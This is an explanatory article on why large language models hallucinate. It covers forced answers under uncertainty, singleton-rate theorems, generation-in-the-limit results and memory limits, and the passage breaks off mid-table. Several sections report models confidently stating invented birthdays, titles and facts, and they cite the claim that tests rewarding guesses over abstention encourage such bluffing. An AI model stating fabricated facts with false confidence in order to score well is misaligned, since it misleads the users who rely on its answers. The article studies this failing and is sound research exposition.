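# Hallucination in large language models: forced answers under uncertainty, causes in the training data, and the limits of the compression analogy

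## How a language model answers when it does not know

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. By repeating this calculation, it can write a whole reply to a question. Its replies are rarely wrong about facts that come up often, such as the capitals of countries, but they are often fluent, specific and false when the facts are obscure. Researchers call these false replies hallucinations. The term is disputed because it properly refers to a disorder of perception, and some prefer "confabulation". OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

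The best-known example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

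Newer models did no better on a similar test. In November 2025, the same researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, "What does PGGB stand for?" (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). One reply gave a term from statistics, another an investment fund and the third a kind of group purchase. All three were wrong, and none included a question about where the user had seen the letters.

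### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

"Hallucination" has changed its meaning, and people can still mean different things by it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover statements that are false about the world.

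The same reply can be a hallucination under one meaning and correct under the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while someone who studies general knowledge would call it correct.

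A model can make the first sort of error without lacking any knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, 1. The prompt about the birthday, by contrast, contains no clue to the date. It is a closed-book question, which a model has to answer from its training alone, without a supplied document or a web search.

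Some researchers identify hallucinations by comparing a model's output with its training data rather than with the facts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although Paris has hosted the Games since. The paper classes this as a factual error and not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. It does class a glowing description of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore as a hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it. The choice of definition hardly matters when otherwise accurate training data omit a person's birthday, because an invented date is unsupported by the data and almost certainly false.

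*HalluLens* includes questions about things that do not exist, to test whether a model declines to answer. RAGTruth, another test set, consists of answers written from supplied documents, in which people have marked the unsupported words. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses both.

### From probabilities to a sentence

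Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), and at every step it assigns a probability to each of them.

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain that a language model uses the text so far to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives every token a probability, and these probabilities, which sum to one, are called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's toy example, the vocabulary has four words and the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax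 turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The model has so far produced only a list of probabilities, and choosing a token from it is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Most systems sample, because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive. They usually adjust the probabilities first by dividing every score by a setting called temperature before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

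The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The finished text does not show the rejected options, so a reader who sees "all" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.99. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for every later step, just like the user's own words, so if the first half of an answer was a guess, the second half still builds on it.

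### A birthday with 365 candidates

Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born, and that it will reply with a date. Leave out 29 February. The sensible distribution gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. (Real birthdays are slightly uneven. *Language-based Examples in the Statistics Classroom* (2014) cites American figures for 1978 with over 10% fewer births on weekends and holidays, which would barely change the sum.)

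The model writes the date one token at a time, and the probability of the date is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each two-digit number is one token and the day comes first, "15" gets probability 12/365, because every month has a 15th. Each of the twelve months then gets 1/12, so the probability of 15-06 is 12/365 × 1/12 = 1/365, the correct probability for a single date. Only seven months have a 31st, so "31" gets 7/365 and each of those months then gets 1/7. The product is again 1/365.

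When a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it still outputs one exact date, which is wrong 364 times in 365. Greedy decoding does not help, because it breaks the tie by picking a date that is no more likely to be right than any other. The output "15-06" shows none of the uncertainty in the distribution, so it looks exactly like the answer of a model that gave 15 June a probability of 0.99.

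Sampling three times from this flat distribution gives three wrong answers about 99% of the time, and three different dates about as often. DeepSeek-V3's answers fit this pattern, but three samples are too few to distinguish a perfectly flat distribution from a broad one, and the published example does not include the probabilities. The changing dates are still informative. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) treat incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to support any of them, but a user who asks only once does not see that sign.

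### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next token across a large body of text, which for DeepSeek-V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe developers training the model first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. DeepSeek's developers used 1.5 million instruction examples for part of post-training.

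When the training data give no grounds for favoring one answer, it is reasonable to guess that a base model computes a flat distribution over the possible answers, because pretraining discourages concentrated guesses. For each token of training text, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model cannot infer a birthday, spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a penalty of ln 365, about 5.9, whatever the date is. Putting 90% on one date and spreading the rest evenly over the other 364 gives a penalty of only 0.1 if that date is right, but 8.2 if it is wrong. Because the chosen date is nearly always wrong, the average penalty is about 8.2.

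Text that opens with a person's name and "was born on" almost always goes on to give a date, and a base model learns this pattern very well. It cannot learn the correct date if the training data never mention it. The model therefore spreads nearly all the probability thinly across many possible dates, and decoding picks one. Kalai and colleagues use this same unfinished sentence, with Kalai's name, to show how an autocomplete system can spell everything correctly and still make up a birthday. Jurafsky and Martin write that the training methods in their chapter have no way to enforce that the text is true. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the model as predicting a plausible continuation rather than looking up a verified fact.

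### In what sense the answer is forced

When the training data leave 365 possible birthdays open, the model's output still contains only one. "Forced resolution" is a convenient description of this, though not a standard term. How much of it is forced?

A language model can decline to give a definite answer, which is called abstention, even though the decoding procedure must pick a token at every step. To stop, the model must also produce a token, the end marker. Asked for Kalai's birthday, it could reply "I don't know" or "sometime in autumn", which would have been true. The model computes the probability of these replies as it does for a specific date, by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. How often it abstains depends on how much probability training has moved onto such replies.

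If a model has no information about a person's birthday, abstains with probability a, and otherwise picks evenly among the 365 dates, its chance of giving a false date is (1 − a) × 364/365. That chance is 99.7% when a is zero, just under 50% when a is one half, and about 1% when a is 0.99. The error rate falls even though the model has learned nothing more about the birthday. As an extreme example, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate but would be of little use. It consists of a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

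Measured abstention varies enormously. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers made up 200 species names and asked 57 models to classify them, with "NA" as a permitted reply for an unknown species. The share of false answers ran from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. If the need to produce a next token were enough to force a made-up answer, no model could have come near 0.5%. Nor is size the whole story, since the full GPT-5 did slightly worse than the small gpt-5-nano, at 2.5%. (A model that replied "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly on these names, so a low figure here is a sign of willingness to abstain and says little about knowledge.)

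OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The two models were right about equally often, but the newer one made far fewer errors because it abstained more. OpenAI's researchers attribute guessing partly to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

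A "hallucination rate" needs a stated denominator. In the same figures, the rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26% of all questions but 54% of the questions it attempted. o4-mini attempted nearly every question, so its two rates are almost the same, at 75% and 76%.

### Concentration, tone and correctness

It is easy to run together a concentrated distribution, a confident tone and a correct answer. Each can occur without the others.

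An answer's tone depends on its wording and may not reflect the model's uncertainty. In the worked example, "15-06" sounds certain because a bare date leaves no room to express doubt, but the model gave every candidate date the same probability. Adding "I'm fairly sure" would only add more tokens, which the model also picks by probability.

A model can concentrate its probability on a false answer. The model with old training data may put nearly all its probability on Tokyo. A low temperature setting can also concentrate the distribution. If the temperature is low enough, a model with only a slight preference for 15 June will print 15 June every time, even though it has no more information about the date than before. A model might also split its probability between "15 June" and "June 15", which looks like uncertainty when measured over tokens, although both answers give the same date. Li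 and Du therefore measure disagreement between the meanings of sampled answers.

A correct answer can also be luck. A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about one time in 365, and its correct guess will look no different from the wrong ones.

Calibration is the agreement between the probability given to an answer and how often such answers turn out to be right. The usual example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage she uses. Calibration guarantees less than it seems to, because in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning without checking the weather is perfectly calibrated.

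A model with a flat distribution over birthdays gives each date a probability of 1/365, and over many people its guesses are right one time in 365. Its probabilities are therefore calibrated, even though almost every date it prints is false. A program with access to the probabilities could, for example, replace any date below 50% with "I don't know", but a person reading "15-06" sees only the date.

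## Proofs about facts the training data leave open

If a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives a date anyway, the date is almost certainly wrong. How often that happens depends on what share of the facts that come up are missing from the training data. Nobody can list the missing facts, but an old statistical method can estimate that share. Theorists have used it to prove that, under some conditions, base models must make errors at a certain rate.

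### Estimating what is missing

Alan Turing devised the Good-Turing estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that ten birthday notices mention one person four times, another three times and three people once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next notice will be about someone new. Its Good-Turing estimate is the share of notices about people who appear exactly once, which here is 3 in 10.

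We can see why by removing each notice in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. In three of the ten cases they do not, so the removed notice would have been new to someone who had read the rest. The estimate works for any distribution and improves with more data. With 100 million samples, it is within 0.0006 of the true missing mass with 99% probability, according to a formula that Kalai and colleagues take from earlier work.

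Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to language models and arbitrary facts, which no one can infer from a rule or pattern. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a program writes whole sentences of this sort by picking likely words, almost all of them will be false, because there are far more lunches people could have eaten than lunches they did eat.

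The argument assumes an idealized world in which every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and false candidates far outnumber true ones. After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a condition called regularity. If the missing mass is 20%, one new document in five would contain a fact absent from the training data. A model that imitates the documents well will also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It cannot tell which are true, and nearly all the candidates are false, so nearly all of the unseen statements it produces are hallucinations.

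The formal result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the corpus is large and few of the candidates are true. If half of all posts about people's lunches report a fact that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it writes about.

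Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the probability it gives to a piece of information, however worded, matches on average how often that information occurs in the text. For example, the statements that a calibrated model produces with a probability of one in a million each have an average frequency of one in a million in the text. Calibration over single tokens would not be enough for the theorem. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated in that way and write mostly gibberish.

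### From writing answers to checking them

The 2023 theorem did not cover prompts or the reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues later added both. They also proved the result differently, by comparing the task of writing a valid answer with the easier task of recognizing one.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and set up a test called "Is it valid?" Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which contains no errors. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong verdicts on this test, and err the share of errors in what the model itself writes. Then, for every model,

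err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the gap between the probability that a text written by the model passes the threshold and the probability that a text from the training distribution does.

The birthday example provides a check on the bound. For one person, there is one true date and 364 false ones, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which carries half the weight of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so the two probabilities that δ compares are both zero, and δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

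The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of error separately. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|, while its probability in the test is only 1/(2|E|). The model's error rate on such texts is therefore at least twice the classifier's. If the classifier rejects a valid text, some of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must place the same total probability there. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

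Pretraining should make δ small. Suppose that 40% of the training text lies above the threshold, but the model puts only 30% of its probability there. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a number slightly larger than one, then rescaling so that everything sums to one, would move the 30% closer to 40% and lower the model's average penalty in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which this adjustment changes the penalty. If training has settled at a minimum, δ is therefore at or near zero, provided that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. This is a weak requirement, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible text the same probability meets it.

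### The singleton bound in numbers

For arbitrary facts the two approaches meet. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability, any training algorithm then produces a model for which

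err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays that is 364. Take a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, so that δ is zero. The bound then depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples (N) | Correction for sample size | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | −0.13 |
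| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

At 100,000 examples the bound is below zero and carries no information, since no error rate can be negative. It turns positive at about 330,000. The familiar shorthand, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, is a good approximation only for very large N. (N counts examples of this kind of fact, so the trillions of tokens in a modern training set do not settle the matter.)

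Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that nearly reaches the bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the training distribution does on that question and otherwise picks a date uniformly at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the theorem's lower bound of 18% could not be much higher.

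This algorithm gets every singleton right because it has memorized them all. Its errors are all coverage errors, meaning wrong answers about facts missing from the training data, in this case people's birthdays. The formula uses the number of singletons only because it is a good estimate of how many questions will be about missing facts. A real model may also get singletons wrong, but the theorem does not depend on that additional failure.

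One step in the proof shows why a cleverer training method cannot help. A model's output cannot depend on answers that the training data leave out, so Kalai and colleagues can treat those answers as if they were drawn after training. The model's probabilities for each unseen birthday are then already fixed when the true date is drawn, and the classifier built from them does no better on average than a coin toss.

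### Spelling, capitals and invented references

The same inequality also accounts for what models do well. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the bound is close to zero. Country capitals have no such pattern, but each one appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and the theorem doesn't imply that the model must make errors. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on statements such as 17 < 124,398, which it may never have seen but could work out.

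Removing false statements from the training data would not solve the problem, because the theorems already assume data with no falsehoods. Real data contain many, and models repeat some of them, but removing them would not add the missing birthdays. Adding more true sentences would help with the facts they contain.

A model can still make errors when the singleton rate is low, because it may be badly suited to its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot tell which one needs "her mind" and which needs "his mind". Its error rate over the two sentences is at least one half, no matter how much text it trains on. They attribute DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK to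 a milder version of this problem, since the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

The statistical account has difficulty explaining invented references. Scholars publicize their work, so a typical article appears on its author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, in several indexes and in other people's bibliographies. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data. Yet made-up articles and books have been among the most notorious hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the models gave three different wrong titles and dated the work to 2002, 2005 and 2007. Kalai had completed it in 2001.

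This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a minimum and allows any number of additional errors, but the theorem does not explain those additional errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues also attribute the errors to a poor model, noting that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is plausible, and proofs about limited memory make it more precise, but neither paper tests it on references. If it is right, better storage or a database lookup could fix the invented titles, though neither would reveal a birthday that the training data never mention if the lookup were limited to that same data.

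### Validity and breadth

A separate line of work studies what a program could learn from examples in unlimited time, without using probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary secretly picks a "language" from a known list and reveals its members one at a time. Each language on the list is an infinite set of strings. After each reveal, the program must produce a new string, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to the language. The program wins if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language.

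Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most interesting lists of languages, it is impossible to work out which one the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it is still possible to produce valid new strings for every countable list.

An example adapted from their paper uses integers in place of strings. The candidate languages are "all the integers" and, for each starting point, "every integer from here upward". Suppose the adversary has revealed numbers between −5 and 40. The program can safely output 41, then 42, because every candidate that fits the evidence contains them. It can continue this way without determining whether −6 belongs. But if it produces only safe outputs, it will never produce most of the negative numbers, even if the language contains them all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method has the same defect. Early on it produces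 too much, including invalid strings, and later its output is confined to an ever smaller part of the language. They asked whether this tension between validity and breadth is unavoidable.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of candidate languages, no program can achieve breadth without producing invalid strings. Breadth here means that the program can eventually produce every string in the language that it has not yet seen. If a program could do that without ever producing an invalid string, its range of possible outputs could be used to identify the language, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible for such lists. The proof needs a way to check whether a program could produce a given string, which always exists for programs that write one token at a time, as language models do. The result still holds if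 the program may omit a finite number of strings, provided that its range of outputs must eventually stop changing.

That did not rule out breadth for programs of some other design. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Charikar and Pabbaraju, addressed the same question. Kalavasis and colleagues credit the pair with a list of candidates for which no program of any design can achieve breadth.

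The result is very different when the learner also sees invalid examples. In the game with integers, a learner that sees −5 and is told that −6 is invalid can infer that the language starts at −5. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with both valid and invalid examples, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list of languages. They regard this as an argument for post-training, in which people or programs mark some of a model's replies as bad.

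More recent papers examine how much breadth a program can gain by allowing a given amount of error. The answer depends on the list of candidates. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), every combination of error rate and breadth is the best achievable for some list, and for certain lists a higher error rate adds no breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) introduces a deadline for covering the language. The deadline sharpens the conflict between validity and breadth, but a program that makes occasional errors can still achieve breadth.

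These theorems apply only indirectly to birthdays. If the "language" is the set of all true statements, a model that recites its training data is valid but narrow. But the theorems concern infinite sets and what happens eventually, so they don't give an error rate for a model trained on a particular corpus. A question about one person's birthday also doesn't require breadth. A model can abstain on it and still write varied, valid text about other things.

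### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem applies only to calibrated models, and a developer can choose to build a model that isn't calibrated.

If "I don't know" also counts as valid in the earlier example of a person with one true birthday and 364 false ones, a model that always gives that reply has an error rate of zero, even when the training distribution always gives the date. The classifier still wrongly rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. But δ is now 1, because the model's reply always passes the threshold and nothing in the training distribution does, so the bound falls just below zero. In the larger example, with 100 million training examples and a bound of 0.18, a δ of 0.18 is enough to remove the guarantee of errors.

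In these theorems, calibration refers to imitating the training text, so a model can give it up without being dishonest about its own confidence. A model that abstains exactly when it lacks the answer counts as miscalibrated, because it abstains more often than the people who wrote its training data. Most people would not call a weather forecaster miscalibrated for making no forecast on days when she had no data.

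This also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. Kalai and colleagues allow for any number of such replies. If 30% of the replies to a question about a date are "I don't know", a calibrated model learns to abstain 30% of the time and to give a date the other 70%, whether or not it has learned the right one. The people who wrote "I don't know" were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which are not the same as the model's.

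Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, derive a bound on hallucination that does not depend on calibration, so giving up calibration looks less promising as a way to avoid hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Under the same regularity assumption, nearly all such statements are false. For example, if true statements are at most a thousandth as numerous as unseen ones, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's innovation is hallucination. A model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its training data.

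The result is compatible with the escape by abstention. "I don't know" is a sentence that training data contain many times over, so a model that says it is not innovating. What Das and Srivastava rule out is a model that keeps making new claims about arbitrary facts and gets them right. (They rule this out by assumption as much as by proof. In their framework a new but correct sum would not fit, because regularity means that the training data give no reason to prefer any unseen statement over another.)

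Without an extra assumption about how likely the unseen facts are, one of the bounds in Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper gets weaker as the corpus grows, until it no longer guarantees any hallucination. This might suggest that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on corpus size, but their bound in terms of missing mass is smaller by a factor of K + 1, where K is the maximum number of true statements. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees a hallucination rate of only about one in five million outputs.

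They also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from up to six preceding words. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges marked as hallucinations. But the judges had to decide whether each sentence could be a review, which tests for nonsense more than for falsehood.

Other claims of inevitability come from the theory of computation. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination as a failure to identify the function that the model is supposed to compute. No program can identify every function, so on that definition every model hallucinates somewhere. The definition does not seem to allow for abstention, which is the source of much of the dispute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a request to decrypt a coded message. There may be no feasible program that can find the answer, but "I don't know"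 is a valid reply that a program can always give.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Santosh Vempala, who worked with them on both theorems, said in a talk that post-training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. That is true, but a model could reach zero by abstaining on every question. A useful model has to abstain only when it does not know the answer, and none of these proofs shows how well a real model can tell what it knows from what it does not.

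### From the theorems to released assistants

The bounds hold for any architecture and any training method, but they are hard to apply to released assistants. Post-training changes how often an assistant abstains, so there is no reason to expect a small δ. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. As Kalai and Vempala note, those measurements used multiple-choice questions, and calibration over freely written facts is much harder to measure.

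The singleton rate of 20% is also an illustration, not a measurement. Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts could appear only once even in training data drawn from the entire web, because developers remove duplicates, many natural collections keep a constant share of items that appear exactly once however large they grow, and minutes of public meetings are full of details nobody repeats. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish the rate for any particular model. Experiments with artificial data, where researchers control how often each fact appears, have tested the relationship between the singleton rate and hallucination more directly.

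Departures from the idealized setting can raise or lower the error rate. Kalai and colleagues stress those that raise it, such as falsehoods in the training data or users' questions that differ from those in training. Kalai and Vempala also mention some that could lower it. For example, a model can learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day. Documents that contain several related facts may also make hallucination less likely, in which case the bound would not apply.

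The theorems also treat every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just as an entirely false one does, and a vague date such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. The bounds describe averages over many questions, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular date is made up.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models able to abstain keep making errors because tests reward guessing. Abbott rejects this explanation in a blog post, *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*. He agrees that training text doesn't label statements as true or false, and thinks this is enough to explain the errors. He argues that developers train language models to write fluently and should not expect them to judge truth as well, any more than they would expect a 3D printer to judge whether the objects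 it makes are fit for use. In his view, hallucination is therefore built into such systems, and rewarding them for expressing uncertainty conflicts with their purpose.

Abbott is right that nothing in pretraining distinguishes a true birthday from a plausible false one, and the theorems establish much the same point formally. But his conclusion about the remedy does not follow, because a model can get the missing labels in post-training, while a printer receives no reports about which of its objects broke. The difference in abstention rates between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that developers can change how often a model declines to guess.

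## Proofs and tests about limited memory

A model can also get a fact wrong after seeing it in training. It has a fixed number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it uses them for grammar and arithmetic as well as for facts such as birthdays. If there isn't room to store every fact exactly, the model stores some imperfectly and may give wrong answers about them. These are storage errors, as distinct from coverage errors.

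### The price of an exact copy

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1950s, is the mathematics of storing information in too little space to keep it exactly. The rate is the number of bits used to store each item, and the distortion is the amount of error in the retrieved version. For any given distortion, no method can go below a certain rate.

Take a long list of random digits. An exact copy needs log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits per digit. If one digit in ten may be wrong, 2.54 bits are enough, and if half may be wrong, 0.74. These figures come from a standard formula for items with K equally likely values, of which a share D may be wrong:

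R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). This saves memory because one stored list can represent every list that differs from it in only a few places, which leaves fewer lists to distinguish.

The most efficient codes spread the error over the whole list, which leaves every digit somewhat unreliable. The obvious method, keeping some digits exactly and guessing the rest, takes more space. To get half the list right this way, one could keep 44% of the digits and guess the other 56%, a tenth of which would be right by luck. That takes 1.48 bits per digit, twice the minimum.

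### Coverage and storage in one formula

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply this to a model that answers questions from memory. There are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. The model has seen the answers to M of them, has B bits in which to store them, and must answer every question. Then

error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact. The first term is storage error. The second is coverage error, since a guess about an unseen fact is right one time in K.

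With K = 10, storing an exact answer takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. Suppose there are 5,000 questions and the model has seen all the answers. If it stores 48 exactly and guesses the rest, it gets 89.1% of the questions wrong. If it spreads the 160 bits as well as possible over all 5,000 facts, it gets 83.1% wrong. Spreading is better for a model that has to answer everything, although none of its answers can be trusted. A model that may abstain could give the 48 answers it has stored exactly, decline the other 4,952, and make no errors.

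Wang and colleagues looked for storage errors in real models by teaching them made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. As a stand-in for memory, they used the rank, a setting that determines the add-on's size. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, gave the wrong digit for a name in its fine-tuning data. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

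| Number of facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern at rank 16, with its error rate rising from 29% on 8,192 facts to 82% on 28,672. The researchers also asked a DeepSeek model about names it had never seen. It was wrong about 90% of the time regardless of how many facts it had learned, so coverage error stayed about the same while storage error rose.

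It is less clear that the add-ons ran out of room. A full memory should still hold about as much when it is given more facts. By the formula for R(D), the rank-64 add-on must have held at least 20,500 bits to get 89.5% of 8,192 digits right. Spread over 28,672 facts, the same number of bits would allow an error rate of about 51%. The measured rate was 71%, which requires only about 5,700 bits. Something else was probably going wrong. The training was short, with each fact appearing only 20 times, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a model needs about 1,000 exposures to a fact to store it at full efficiency. Wang and colleagues claim only that the errors move in the direction the theory predicts, and their results support that.

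### Telling stored facts from invented ones

The formula for storing 48 answers and declining everything else leaves out the memory needed to record which questions have stored answers. Identifying those 48 among the 5,000 questions would take about 387 bits, more than twice as many as the answers themselves. A model short of memory has to use an approximate list, which will wrongly identify some invented claims as stored ones.

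Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out how many. They treat factual recall as membership testing, in which the model gives a claim such as "Kalai was born on 15 June" a score between 0 and 1 for whether it belongs to the set of facts. They assume that the facts are scattered at random among a far larger number of plausible false claims. They also assume a closed world, in which every claim missing from the training data is false, which rules out coverage errors. Any remaining error is therefore due to limited memory.

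Ordinary software has done this job since 1970 with a Bloom filter. To store an item, the program uses several scrambling functions, each of which picks a position in a long row of bits, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an item, it checks whether all of the item's bits are 1. Every stored item passes, but so do a few items that were never stored, because the stored items happened to set all of their bits.

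A counting argument shows how well any such filter can do. Suppose a filter accepts all n facts and also a share q of the false claims. If the facts are a random selection, a particular setting of the memory has only about a qⁿ chance of accepting all of them. To cope with whatever set of facts turns up, the memory needs at least 1/qⁿ possible settings, which comes to log₂(1/q) bits per fact. Turned around, the share of false claims that pass is at least

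q* = 2^(−bits per fact)

For one person's birthday, with 364 false dates, this gives:

| Bits per fact | False claims accepted | False dates accepted, out of 364 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 91 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11 |
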